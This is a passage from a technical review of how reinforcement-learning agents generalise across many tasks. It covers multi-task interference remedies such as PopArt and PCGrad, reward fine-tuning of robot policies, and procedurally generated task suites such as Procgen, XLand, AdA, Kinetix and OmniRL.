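These figures are guarantees for a deliberately simple case, in which actions have the same fixed effects in every task and the agent can already estimate the best achievable reward in each. Malik and colleagues call the positive result preliminary and several steps removed from practice. The negative result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that real collections of tasks are this hard. Malik and colleagues expect the exact condition for efficient generalisation to lie somewhere between the two results.

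Theory is even less helpful when test tasks come from a different distribution than the training tasks. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the training tasks as independent samples from one distribution and studies performance on another. More samples teach the agent more about the training distribution, but if it contains only machines with a fixed winning arm, they can't teach the agent about machines whose winning arm alternates. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier findings from robot-arm experiments, which used far fewer tasks than the theory covers. Leading meta-learning methods usually struggled to adapt to an unseen manipulation task after training on ten tasks, or even on 45.

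## Training one network on many control tasks

Networks trained with reward on many tasks often have difficulty with those tasks, even before they are tested on new ones. Learning one task can interfere with learning another, leaving a single network worse at the tasks than separate networks would be.

Interference has two main sources. Tasks with large rewards can dominate the learning, and different tasks can require opposite changes to the same weights.

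### Rewards on different scales

In a common version of the policy-gradient method, each action changes the weights by an amount proportional to

(G − v) × ∇ log π(a).

Here G is the return that followed action a, v is the critic's estimate of that return, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more likely. G − v is how much better the result was than the critic's estimate.

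Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained one network on 57 Atari games. The average return their agent tracked rose above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never above 15 in Bowling. If a run goes 10% better than expected, the difference is 250 in Crazy Climber and 1.5 in Bowling, so Crazy Climber changes the shared weights about 170 times as much. The network will mostly learn Crazy Climber, even though nobody chose to prioritize it.

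The usual remedy for differences in reward size between tasks was to clip each reward to a fixed maximum size. This changes the goal, because an agent that gets the same reward for a small prize as for a large one learns to collect prizes often rather than maximize its score. Clipping also doesn't correct for how often rewards arrive, so a game that gives a reward every second still produces larger returns than one that gives a reward every minute. Returns also grow as the agent improves, so a designer can't set the right scale in advance.

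PopArt rescales each task's returns during training. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of those returns, and the agent learns from (G − μ)/σ instead of the raw return G. A prediction error of one standard deviation then has the same weight in every task.

But when μ and σ change, the same critic output represents a different return. Suppose the critic outputs 5 for some state when μ = 0 and σ = 1, so it predicts a return of 5. New experience then moves μ to 3 and σ to 2. If the output stayed at 5, the prediction would jump to 2 × 5 + 3 = 13, and the critic would have to relearn the old value. PopArt rescales the critic's last layer at the same time, so the output becomes 1 and the prediction stays at 2 × 1 + 3 = 5.

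The table compares Hessel and colleagues' agent with and without PopArt. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. The Atari figures are medians over the 57 games. The last column is the mean over DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds that test skills such as navigation and memory.

| Agent | Atari, clipped rewards | Atari, original rewards | DMLab-30 |
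|---|---|---|---|
| Without PopArt | 59.7% | 0.3% | 60.6% |
| With PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% | 73.5% |

With the original rewards, the agent without PopArt learned nothing in at least half of the games. PopArt gives each task its own output in the critic, which adds some capacity, but the improvement came from the rescaling, since an agent with separate outputs and no rescaling did slightly worse than the ordinary one. The finished agent's policy never received a task label, so it had to infer from the screen which game it was playing.

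In 2018, this agent became the first single agent to exceed median human performance across all 57 games. The result is evidence that it can perform well on the many tasks it trained on, but provides very little evidence about new ones. Only two of the 30 DMLab tasks had separate test versions, so the agent's test score of 72.8% comes almost entirely from tasks it had practised.

### Gradients that conflict

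Tasks can interfere even when their rewards have the same scale. A task's gradient is a list with one number per weight, and it gives the direction in which a small change to the weights improves the task fastest. Take a network with only two weights and two tasks, with gradients

g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.8, 0.6).

The first task improves when the first weight rises, while the second task improves when the first weight falls and the second weight rises. The dot product of the two gradients, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products, is 1 × (−0.8) + 0 × 0.6 = −0.8. Because it is negative, a small step along either gradient makes the other task worse.

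Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed removing the part of each gradient that points against the other. Their method, PCGrad, replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂ = (1, 0) + 0.8 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.48).

The new gradient is perpendicular to g₂, so a small step along it has no effect on the second task. The same operation turns g₂ into (0, 0.6), and PCGrad updates the network along the sum of the two, (0.36, 1.08). If two gradients don't conflict, PCGrad leaves them unchanged, so training on one task can still improve another.

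In this example PCGrad hardly matters, because the plain sum of the gradients, (0.2, 0.6), points in the same direction as PCGrad's update and also improves both tasks. This is always true for two gradients of equal length. PCGrad makes a difference when one task dominates, for example when the second gradient is ten times longer, at (−8, 6).

| Gradients | Method | Step | Effect on task 1 | Effect on task 2 |
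|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | plain sum | (0.2, 0.6) | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Equal length | PCGrad | (0.36, 1.08) | +0.36 | +0.36 |
| Second ten times longer | plain sum | (−7, 6) | −7 | +92 |
| Second ten times longer | PCGrad | (0.36, 6.48) | +0.36 | +36 |

For a very small step, the plain sum still gives the largest total improvement, but it makes the first task worse. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict does serious damage only when it coincides with such an imbalance and with high curvature, meaning that the gradients change quickly as the weights move. They call this combination the "tragic triad". Under these conditions, a real step helps the dominant task less than its gradient predicts and harms the other task more. When they trained an agent on two robot tasks, reaching for a point and pressing a button, the triad was common until the agent started to solve the second task.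 This fits their explanation, but the test was small.

Their larger test used Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks in which a robot arm pushes, picks up or places objects on a table. Researchers usually train on ten tasks (MT10) or all 50 (MT50), and the positions of objects and targets vary within each task. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) points out the further difficulty that the same entry in the robot's observation can mean different things in different tasks.

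With ordinary training, one shared policy learned fewer than half of the skills in either MT10 or MT50. With PCGrad, it learned all of the skills in MT10 and about 70% of those in MT50. Separate agents eventually did equally well, but they needed about 2 million more steps of experience on MT10 and 15 million more on MT50.

If two tasks' gradients point in exactly opposite directions, PCGrad reduces both to zero and learning stops, although Yu and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because gradient estimates are noisy. With three or more tasks, removing a gradient's conflict with the third task can bring back its conflict with the second, so the result depends on the order in which PCGrad handles the tasks. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, and that its reliance on a random order suggests the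 conflicting part of a gradient may not always be the part to remove.

### Training specialists first

Another way to avoid interference is distillation, in which researchers train a separate specialist on each task, then train one network to copy them all. The copying network gets a target action for every situation, so differences in reward scale no longer matter. Gato learned in much the same way, which suggests that learning many skills together from reward is harder than fitting them into one set of weights.

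Distillation loses much of the benefit of training on many tasks. Yu and colleagues note that it gives up the efficiency of joint training, because each specialist learns from scratch. A specialist that never finds its first reward also gets no help from the others, even if one of them has learned the movement it needs.

### Larger critics

In 2025, distillation and imitation were still the usual ways to build an agent for many tasks. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, showed that joint training from reward could do better than separate training if the critic was large and stable enough. Their method, BRC, makes three changes to a standard algorithm:

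- The critic is much larger than usual and contains normalisation layers that keep it stable. When they enlarged an ordinary critic, it got worse.
- The critic assigns probabilities to a range of possible returns instead of predicting one number. With the usual squared error, a miss of 1,000 produces a gradient a thousand times as large as a miss of 1. With probabilities, the gradient at each output always lies between −1 and 1. BRC also divides each task's rewards by the highest return the agent has achieved on it so far.
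- Each task has an embedding, a short list of numbers that the network receives along with its observation and adjusts during training. Tasks that involve similar robot bodies ended up with similar embeddings.

Nauman and colleagues tested every combination of these changes and attributed about 60% of the improvement to the larger critic. Gradients also conflicted less often as the critic grew, plausibly because a larger network has more room to keep incompatible tasks apart. The drop in conflicts suggests that a big enough network may not need PCGrad.

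The experiments covered 283 tasks, including robot hands, walking humanoids and Atari games, but no network was trained on more than 85 of them. On 20 tasks for a simulated humanoid with dexterous hands, the shared network reached the level of the best single-task method with 40 times fewer updates, though it had data from all 20 tasks, more than any single specialist had. Critics trained on one task stopped improving at about 64 million parameters, while those trained on many kept improving beyond 250 million.

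When Nauman and colleagues trained networks on three, six or nine humanoid tasks, scores on the three tasks common to all the runs rose with the number of tasks. This contradicts the older view that adding tasks to a network hurts performance and that the harm should be kept small.

The same networks also learned three new humanoid tasks better when they had trained on more tasks beforehand. In another experiment, a network learned to handle 85 differently shaped objects with a robot hand and was then tested on 29 new shapes. The researchers kept its weights fixed and used only 300 steps of experience to choose the most suitable of the existing embeddings. It succeeded more than 90% of the time. Both are good results on held-out tasks, though in the hand experiment only the objects' shapes were new.

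Hansen, Su and Wang (2025), in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, used a wider variety of tasks. They built a set of 200 control tasks with written instructions and demonstrations, and trained a single agent, Newt, on it. Newt learns a world model and takes the instruction as an input. The tasks come from ten domains, which *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as ranging from robot manipulation and walking to navigation and arcade games.

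Hansen and colleagues report that Newt scored higher and learned from less data than strong alternatives, and that it adapted quickly to unseen tasks. But in their notes on the trained models, they say they don't expect the models to generalise reliably to new tasks without further training. Of the three kinds of general competence, Newt has breadth and some ability to learn quickly, but not dependable success at the first attempt.

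### Adding reward to a pretrained robot policy

In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether practice with reward on some tasks would also improve a robot policy on others. While BRC starts from random weights, they started from π₀.₅, a policy that had already learned from a very large collection of examples. It takes camera images and a written instruction and produces short sequences of movements.

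In their main experiments, a simulated robot had to pick up a named object in a home. The benchmark, MolmoSpaces, has 18 kinds of object with about 55 scenes for each, and each pairing of object and scene counts as one task. The training sets contained 1, 4, 16, 64 or 144 tasks. The largest had 12 kinds of object in 12 scenes each, and the others followed the same pattern. The researchers chose the tasks so that π₀.₅ succeeded about 30% of the time on average in every set, so the larger sets were no easier.

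That starting level largely removes the problem of sparse reward. The robot made 20 attempts at each task before every round of learning, so the first round would yield about six successes per task on average. Most runs had ten rounds.

Korniak and colleagues compared three ways of learning from these attempts.

| Method | What training changes | How the robot acts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered imitation | The policy, which learns to copy its own successful attempts | It follows the policy |
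| Best-of-32 | Only a critic, while the policy stays fixed | The policy proposes 32 movements and the critic picks one |
| OGPO | A critic, and the policy, which learns to produce movements the critic rates highly | It follows the policy |

Filtered imitation copies everything in a successful attempt, including clumsy moves that happened to do no harm. A critic also learns from failed attempts and can rate individual movements. Best-of-32 can only choose among movements that the original policy proposes. If 5% of proposals are good, a batch of 32 has about an 81% chance of containing at least one good movement, but if only 0.1% are good, the chance is about 3%.

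All three methods improved the robot on its training tasks. OGPO improved it most, beating filtered imitation by 43 to 50 percentage points when the robot trained on several tasks. Best-of-32 beat filtered imitation by 15 to 21 points. Robots that practised a single task were still slightly better at it than robots that practised many. However, 16 separate best-of-32 runs needed 2.9 times as many updates as one run on 16 tasks for a similar improvement.

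### What carried over to new scenes and objects

Korniak and colleagues then tested the robots in eight new scenes for each training object, and on six kinds of object that weren't in any training set: atomizers, bowls, forks, knives, remote controls and wine bottles. The robots got no practice on these tasks.

Training on a single task made the robot worse at picking up unfamiliar objects, because it forgot some of what it had learned in pretraining, and helped at most modestly in new scenes. With more training tasks, the methods with a critic improved the robot's performance instead of causing forgetting. Their best gains over the original policy were 58 percentage points in new scenes and 39 points on new objects, which raised success rates from about 30% to roughly 88% and 68%. Filtered imitation gained much less. Korniak and colleagues point to a similar benefit from varied training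 in language models.

The kind of variety mattered as well as the amount. A separate experiment compared adding scenes for one kind of object with adding kinds of object, each in one scene. With eight tasks each, varying the scenes gave results 6.6 points better in new scenes, and varying the objects gave results 9.4 points better on new objects. With OGPO, adding objects raised performance above the original policy on both new scenes and new objects, while 16 scenes of the same object barely helped with new objects.

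A likely reason is that a new kitchen mostly changes what the robot sees, whereas a new object often requires a different grasp. A robot that has practised many grasps has also seen several scenes, but one that has picked up boxes in 16 kitchens has practised only one kind of grasp.

For the methods with a critic, practice on similar objects helped most. For example, practice on spatulas transferred better to knives than practice on boxes did. Filtered imitation did not show this pattern.

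### Where the robot failed

Wine bottles were the clearest failure. The table gives success rates on two of the unfamiliar objects after training on the two largest sets.

| Object | Method | 64 tasks | 144 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomizer | Best-of-32 | 29% | 42% |
| Atomizer | OGPO | 42% | 58% |
| Wine bottle | Best-of-32 | 24% | 44% |
| Wine bottle | OGPO | 9% | 12% |

OGPO, the best method overall, left the robot much worse at picking up wine bottles than before training, as did filtered imitation. Both methods change the policy, and a change that improves the grip on boxes and ladles may spoil a grip the robot rarely practises. Best-of-32 leaves the policy fixed, so the critic can still choose the old grip.

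Korniak and colleagues attribute the late gains on atomizers and wine bottles to the bottle-like objects, such as soap dispensers, that first appear in the set of 144 tasks. That is plausible, but this set also had more scenes per object, and the methods with a critic were trained on it for 15 rounds instead of 10. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

LIBERO, another simulated suite, was a harder test because its tasks differ much more from one another. Unseen tasks often had a different layout and goal and required different movements. The researchers trained on up to 64 of these tasks and tested on 25 others, using only filtered imitation and best-of-32. Neither method improved the robot on the unseen tasks. Filtered imitation caused substantial forgetting, while best-of-32 caused very little. When trained on all 64 tasks, best-of-32 barely improved on the original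 policy even on those tasks. OGPO might have done better, or a few thousand such tasks might have been enough, but the study provides no evidence for either.

### How much of the gain came from the critic

Korniak and colleagues conclude that learning a critic is essential for generalisation. The best evidence is Best-of-32, whose policy never changed, so every improvement on a new object must have come from the critic's choices.

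The comparison with filtered imitation is harder to interpret because the methods differed in other ways too. Filtered imitation adjusted all of π₀.₅, whereas OGPO adjusted only the part that produces movements and left the part that processes images and language unchanged. When the researchers restricted filtered imitation to the same part, its drop in performance on new objects shrank from 10.6 points to 2.2, so some of the forgetting came from changing too much of the network. But this restricted version also improved very little on its training tasks, so the choice of weights can't explain all of OGPO's advantage.

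Korniak and colleagues took a critic trained on 64 tasks and continued training it on new ones. It started well ahead of a fresh critic, but the fresh one caught up within a round and then overtook it. Nauman and colleagues had found the opposite with BRC, where pretrained networks kept their advantage on new tasks. A critic with a stable, layered design helped in both studies. But critics that predict probabilities, which were an important part of BRC, worked poorly across many tasks with π₀.₅. A remedy for interference that works in one setting therefore needs to be tested again in others.

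These results all come from simulation, and every task in the main experiments involved picking things up. The robot also needed some initial success on its training tasks. Within those limits, the results are direct evidence that reward on varied tasks can improve performance on other tasks without further training.

### Better on new tasks while getting worse on old ones

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a case where performance on the training tasks and performance on new tasks moved in opposite directions. They trained teams of agents that have to cooperate, and did so offline, meaning from fixed recordings with no new attempts.

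One of the four environments Hidaoui and colleagues used is a simulated warehouse in which robots must fetch shelves without colliding. The training tasks had between two and eight robots, and the held-out tasks had 16 or 32, often in larger warehouses. As the number of training tasks increased from one to eight, scores on the training tasks fell steadily, but scores on the held-out tasks rose almost without interruption. The average held-out gain across the three methods they tested was 5.4-fold. In the other three environments, training scores stayed fairly high, and held-out scores rose by factors of 3.2, 2.9 and 1.3.

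Adding more recordings of the same warehouse tasks improved the training scores but barely improved the held-out scores. Larger networks improved both, which supports the researchers' view that the smaller networks had run out of capacity.

They also prove a bound that shows how both trends can occur together. If ε is the most that the agent falls short of the best policy on any training task, then its shortfall on a new task is at most

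ε + 2L × d,

where d is the distance from the new task to the nearest training task, and L limits how fast a policy's return can change with that distance. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and L is 1. An agent with one training task might have ε = 0.05 and d = 0.4, for a bound of 0.85. With eight tasks it might do worse on each, at ε = 0.2, but have a much closer neighbour, at d = 0.1. The bound falls to 0.4.

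The researchers couldn't calculate d for their tasks, so they approximated it with simple features such as the numbers of robots and shelves. The bound is also too loose to be useful for a task that is far from all the others. With L = 1 and d = 0.5, the agent could fail completely and still satisfy the bound.

One of the three methods, behavioural cloning, ignores reward but also benefited from extra tasks. It averaged 0.72 across the held-out tasks, where 1 matches the agent that made the recordings. The two methods that used reward averaged 0.75 and 0.70. In the warehouse, those two did clearly better, scoring 0.59 and 0.62 against 0.42 for behavioural cloning. The recordings there contained a wide mix of good and bad play, so a method that could tell them apart had more to learn from. Training on varied tasks therefore helps even without reward, although reward can add to the benefit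 when the recordings vary in quality.

Both the bound and the robot study suggest that an agent does well on new tasks when it has practised something close to them. Preparing an agent for a wide range of tasks this way would take far more training tasks than researchers have built by hand, which is one reason to generate tasks automatically.

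## Agents trained from scratch on generated tasks

A program can easily generate millions of tasks, which lets researchers test learning from reward in nearly pure form. Most of the agents below trained from scratch, without human data.

### More levels of the same game

Procgen provides the simplest test, because only the level changes and the game stays the same. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each of Procgen's 16 games and tested them on new levels. Every agent had 200 million steps of experience, which is about 2 million steps per level for an agent with 100 levels and about 2,000 for one with 100,000.

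In almost every game, the agents trained on few levels did well on those levels and much worse on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. The number needed depends on how much the levels vary. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that about 1,000 levels were enough in MiniGrid, a set of simpler grid worlds. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that strong algorithms still have significant gaps in all 16 Procgen games when trained on the standard protocol's 200 or 500 levels.

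In many Procgen games, adding levels also raised the training score once the set was large enough. In supervised learning, a larger training set usually lowers the training score, because there is more to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which skills from some levels help the agent make progress on others.

The researchers also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, which resembles how earlier agents had been trained on Atari. Each agent began on the first level, moved on when it succeeded and started over when it failed. Most agents became competent at the first several levels. But when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

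On Procgen, larger networks learned faster and generalised better, while a small network often used for Atari almost completely failed to train. Each agent played only one of the games, however. The results show that varied levels can force an agent to learn a skill instead of memorising a route, but learning a new kind of task requires much more.

### How XLand makes a task

In 2021, DeepMind introduced XLand, a simulated 3D environment in which both the layout and the goal change. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a world, a game and a set of co-players.

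The world is the starting layout of floors, ramps, movable objects and players. Objects come in three colours and four shapes. Each player carries a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three seconds.

The game gives every player a goal made of predicates, which are simple statements that are true or false at any moment, such as "I am holding the purple sphere". Predicates use four relations (near, on, seeing and holding) and their negations. The generator joins predicates with "and" to form an option, and joins options with "or" to form a goal:

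(I hold the purple sphere **and** I am near the yellow sphere) **or** (the black cube is on the red floor).

The agent earns a reward of 1 at each step when every predicate in at least one option is true, and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play. Hide and seek needs only one predicate per player. The seeker's goal is to see the opponent, and the hider's is to stay out of the opponent's sight. With about 200 predicates and up to three options of three predicates each, there are more than 10³⁷ possible two-player games.

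The same goal can require very different behaviour in different worlds. An agent whose goal is to be near the purple sphere only has to stand still if the sphere is beside it. If the sphere is rolling down a slope behind a wall, the agent has to find and intercept it, and a co-player may reach it first.

The agent receives a first-person image and a coded version of its own goal. It does not receive the other players' goals or its own reward, which only the training algorithm uses. During play, it has to work out from the image whether it has succeeded.

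### Choosing tasks as the agent improves

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent much. Stooke and colleagues therefore ran the agent and a randomly acting player ten times each on every proposed task, and used the scores to decide which tasks to keep. Under their example thresholds, a task is kept only if the agent never scores above 450, the agent beats random play by more than 2 in every run, and random play averages below 5.

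| Task | Agent's scores in ten runs | Random play's average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 to 800 | 1 | Reject: too easy |
| B | 30 once, otherwise 0 | 0 | Reject: too hard |
| C | 60 to 200 | 40 | Reject: random play is good enough |
| D | 20 to 300 | 1 | Train on it |

As the agent improves, task D becomes too easy and task B may become useful. Researchers call a method that adjusts tasks this way an automatic curriculum. In XLand, the thresholds changed too. Several agents trained in parallel with different thresholds, and when one clearly outperformed another, the system replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly altered the copy's settings.

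Training ran for five generations. In the first two, agents earned reward each time their goal became satisfied or stopped being satisfied, so an agent might have to put a cube on the red floor, take it off, then put it back. This reward encouraged agents to move things around. The ordinary reward, used in later generations, can discourage an agent from touching anything in case it undoes a success it can't observe directly.

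The best agent of each generation became a teacher for the next. New agents learned partly by imitating its choices and partly from reward, and they also played against it. The teacher had also learned from reward, so this added no outside knowledge, but it let each new generation skip the hardest part of the search.

Stooke and colleagues found that plain RL on a fixed distribution of tasks did not succeed. Early in training, agents with neither task selection nor the special exploration reward learned nothing meaningful. In a later comparison, removing only task selection cut the score that agents reached on at least 90% of test tasks by about 65%. So a huge set of tasks and a reward were not enough, even with a lot of computing power. But the selection rule used only the agent's scores and those of random play, so it could run without a person judging which tasks were interesting.

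### What the XLand agents could do

DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each agent in the last generation trained on 3.4 million tasks, drawn from about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. Each agent's training took 200 billion steps, or about 845 years of play at XLand's normal speed.

The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the held-out test tasks, including every one that a human could solve. A single step of reward was enough to count, so an agent could pass a task by satisfying its goal for about an eighth of a second in a two-minute episode.

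The other measures are better evidence of skill. Stooke and colleagues compared the agent's score in each game with that of the best mixture of their reference agents. The final agent's median score was 112% of that standard, and it scored at least 82% on nine out of ten tasks. These are good results, but the standard depends on how well the reference agents played, so a score of 112% doesn't mean the agent played almost perfectly.

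The researchers also designed 42 tasks by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag, none of which appeared in training. The agent averaged 585 points out of a maximum of 900, so it earned at least 65% of the points any agent could earn.

In one of these tasks, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp, which the training generator never produced. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab and walked up it. In another, it shuffled three cubes for about 50 seconds until they were in the required order, then stopped. DeepMind cautions that such behaviour often looks accidental, although it occurs consistently. Trying things until the goal is met is crude, but it works on many tasks.

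The agent failed when it had to cross a chasm, because it fell in and couldn't get out. None of its training worlds contained a place it couldn't escape, so it had never had a reason to avoid one. It also failed when it had to build several ramps in a row, and when it had to lead another player, programmed to follow it, onto a particular floor.

Stooke and colleagues then trained the agent further on some of the hand-designed tasks, one at a time. After 100 million steps, its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the maximum. An agent trained from scratch for the same number of steps reached only 9% and scored zero on most of the tasks. The further training also fixed the agent's failure to lead the other player. The 100 million steps took about 30 minutes to run but correspond to about five months of play.

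### AdA and learning within a few trials

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, could adapt during play without further training. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules to XLand that the agent may have to discover. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and a purple cube may appear. The game can hide the whole rule, or only one of its objects or the relation that triggers it.

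AdA gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The world resets after every trial but the agent's memory doesn't, and unlike the earlier agent, AdA receives its previous reward as input. Training with reward over many such tasks produces a learning procedure that runs in memory, as with the slot machines earlier. If the goal is to hold a purple cube, for example, the agent can use the first trial to try combining objects, and in later trials go straight to the pair that produced the cube.

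AdA trained with one to six trials per task, and on held-out tasks it kept improving when given up to 13. More trials raised its score on over 80% of the held-out tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved at least as quickly as human players who had practised in XLand, especially over the first few trials. The humans reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so comparing rates of improvement is more reliable than comparing final scores.

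People could solve some tasks that AdA couldn't. In one, the player has to use one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. AdA also solved some tasks that people couldn't, probably because those tasks required precise control.

Bauer and colleagues varied the parts of the system to find out which ones mattered.

| Part | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Recurrent network, recurrent network with attention, Transformer | The plain recurrent network failed to adapt; the Transformer did best |
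| Task pool | 200 million or 25 billion tasks | The larger pool gave higher test scores, above all for the larger network |
| Network size | 6 million to 265 million parameters | Larger networks did better, especially with more trials |
| Curriculum | Random tasks, filtered tasks, or tasks with high estimated regret | Both kinds of selection did much better than random tasks; regret did best |

The plain recurrent network compressed everything it had seen into one running summary, and that kind of memory didn't work here. Attention lets a network look up particular earlier moments instead. Regret is the gap between the reward the agent gets on a task and the most it could have got, so choosing tasks by regret favours those with the most room for improvement.

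When Bauer and colleagues trained a network with 265 million parameters from scratch, it did worse than one with 23 million. It overtook the smaller network only after spending its first 4 billion frames learning partly from a small teacher network. The largest network also wasn't always the best choice for a fixed amount of computation. Each of these comparisons used a single training run, although the researchers saw little variation between runs elsewhere.

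Agents also kept improving for longer when they had trained over longer periods. Those trained on at most six trials stopped improving after about 13, while those trained on up to 24, with a longer memory, kept improving over more than 30 minutes of play. A longer memory without the longer training didn't help, because the agents had never learned to use it.

### Kinetix and many different bodies

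In XLand, the agent always has the same body and controls. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) varies both. Its generator builds two-dimensional scenes from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, and the agent controls every motor and thruster in the scene. A scene may contain a car, a walking robot, a grasping arm or an arrangement of parts with no recognizable function.

In every scene, the goal is to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. The agent receives a reward of 1 for success and −1 for touching red, plus small rewards for bringing the green and blue shapes closer together. The researchers trained agents from scratch on tens of millions of random scenes and tested them on 74 hand-designed ones.

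Many random scenes are impossible, and it is hard to tell which. Matthews and colleagues estimated the agent's success rate, p, on each scene and trained it on scenes where p(1 − p) was high. A scene scores 0.25 if the agent solves it half the time, 0.09 if it solves it 10% of the time, and 0 if it always or never solves it, so impossible scenes are excluded automatically. In preliminary tests, the method that AdA's regret curriculum was based on did no better than choosing scenes at random, which suggests that a curriculum essential for one set of tasks may not help with another.

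The agent solved most of the small hand-designed scenes without any practice on them, and some of the medium ones. On large scenes, progress was slow and uneven, partly because more of the random training scenes were probably impossible. The agent also learned to steer unfamiliar bodies towards a target, very well with a car and less well with a snake or random assemblies of parts.

General training can help when reward is sparse. In one scene, a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap, which reduces its reward for getting closer. An agent trained only on this scene never reached the target in a billion steps. The general agent, which had never seen the scene, succeeded about 5% of the time, which was often enough for a little further training to make it reliable.

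Matthews and colleagues stress that this was exceptional and happened in only two of the 74 scenes. More often, general training sped up later learning, though in one scene it slowed learning down. Their generator could in principle have produced any of the test scenes, so even these tests stayed within the range of training.

### Worlds without physics

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, used tasks that share no physics, objects, distances or colours. Their generator, AnyMDP, fills in tables at random. For each of up to 128 states and five actions, a table gives the probability of reaching each next state and the reward for doing so. Most purely random tables would be trivial, so the generator ensures that the most valuable states are hard to reach by chance.

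The agent OmniRL has to learn each new table from its own moves and rewards, using memory alone. It acquired this ability by training to predict the best action in each state, not through reward. A program could calculate those actions because the generator has the complete table. OmniRL is therefore evidence about training on varied tasks, but not about whether reward can produce this ability.

Wang and colleagues provide useful evidence about how many tasks an agent needs. They trained four networks on 128,000 recordings each and varied only how many different tasks the recordings came from. The table shows how much each network's error in predicting the best action fell as the network gained experience of a task.

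| Training tasks | Fall in error, training tasks | Fall in error, new tasks | Steps to an 80% fall, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 81.0% | 17.9% | never reached |
| 1,000 | over 65.4% | 38.0% | never reached |
| 10,000 | at least 86.6% | 84.4% | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | at least 84.5% | 84.8% | 5,100 |

A network trained on 100 tasks can store them all and only has to recognise which one it is facing, but this does not help it in a new world. With 10,000 tasks, storing them becomes impractical, and the network learns how to learn a tabular task. Increasing the number from 10,000 to 128,000 barely improved the final result and made adaptation slower. Wang and colleagues regard slower adaptation as a trade-off for generality, and warn that tests with only a few attempts can make a narrow agent look better than a general one.

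On new random tasks with 64 states, OmniRL reached 91% of the way from random to perfect play in about 7,700 steps. Q-learning took 1.1 million steps to reach 84%. OmniRL also did well on several standard test problems that were not among its training tasks, but on one that involved crossing a slippery frozen lake, it reached 80%, while Q-learning eventually reached 96%.

How well OmniRL handled other problems depended heavily on which generator produced its training tasks. The version trained on AnyMDP reached between 73% and 92% on the slippery lake and on balancing a pendulum. A version trained on Garnet, an older generator that also produces random tables, reached 31% on the lake and 0% on the pendulum.

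The researchers also had to convert some problems into a form OmniRL could handle. They divided the pendulum's continuous motion into 60 states, for example, and found that the agent needed suitably shaped rewards. *ICR-RL* (2025), which proposes a rival method, criticises OmniRL for requiring massive specialised pretraining and for working only in discrete worlds.

### How general these agents are

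The large number of possible tasks makes these agents look more general than they are. "Hold the purple sphere" and "hold the yellow cube" are different tasks in XLand, but an agent that can do one needs to learn very little to do the other. AdA's smaller pool of 200 million tasks came from combining 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, so different tasks reuse the same worlds and games.

XLand's designers kept the controls, physics and building blocks the same in every task so that learning could carry over between tasks. The agents also received their goals in a fixed code, so someone who wanted an agent to tidy a room would have to express "tidy" through relations such as "near" and "on". Stooke and colleagues and Bauer and colleagues tested their agents only inside XLand, so their results can't show what would happen in a world with different controls or physics.

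Within their own task spaces, though, the agents did more than repeat stored solutions. AdA had to discover hidden rules, and no fixed sequence of moves would have worked under all of them. This is evidence that reward can train an agent to learn new tasks quickly, which is one of the three meanings of general competence. The evidence that agents can succeed on the first attempt is weaker, especially for large Kinetix scenes and XLand tasks that require several unfamiliar steps.

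The no-free-lunch theorems leave no basis for transfer other than shared structure, so relying on it isn't a defect in itself. Without shared physics, OmniRL needed thousands of steps to learn a world of 64 states. But the regularities in the training tasks must also hold where the agent will be used, and the chasm in XLand shows what can happen when they don't. To prepare an agent for the real world this way, a generator would have to include most of the regularities that matter there, and none of these generators comes close to that.

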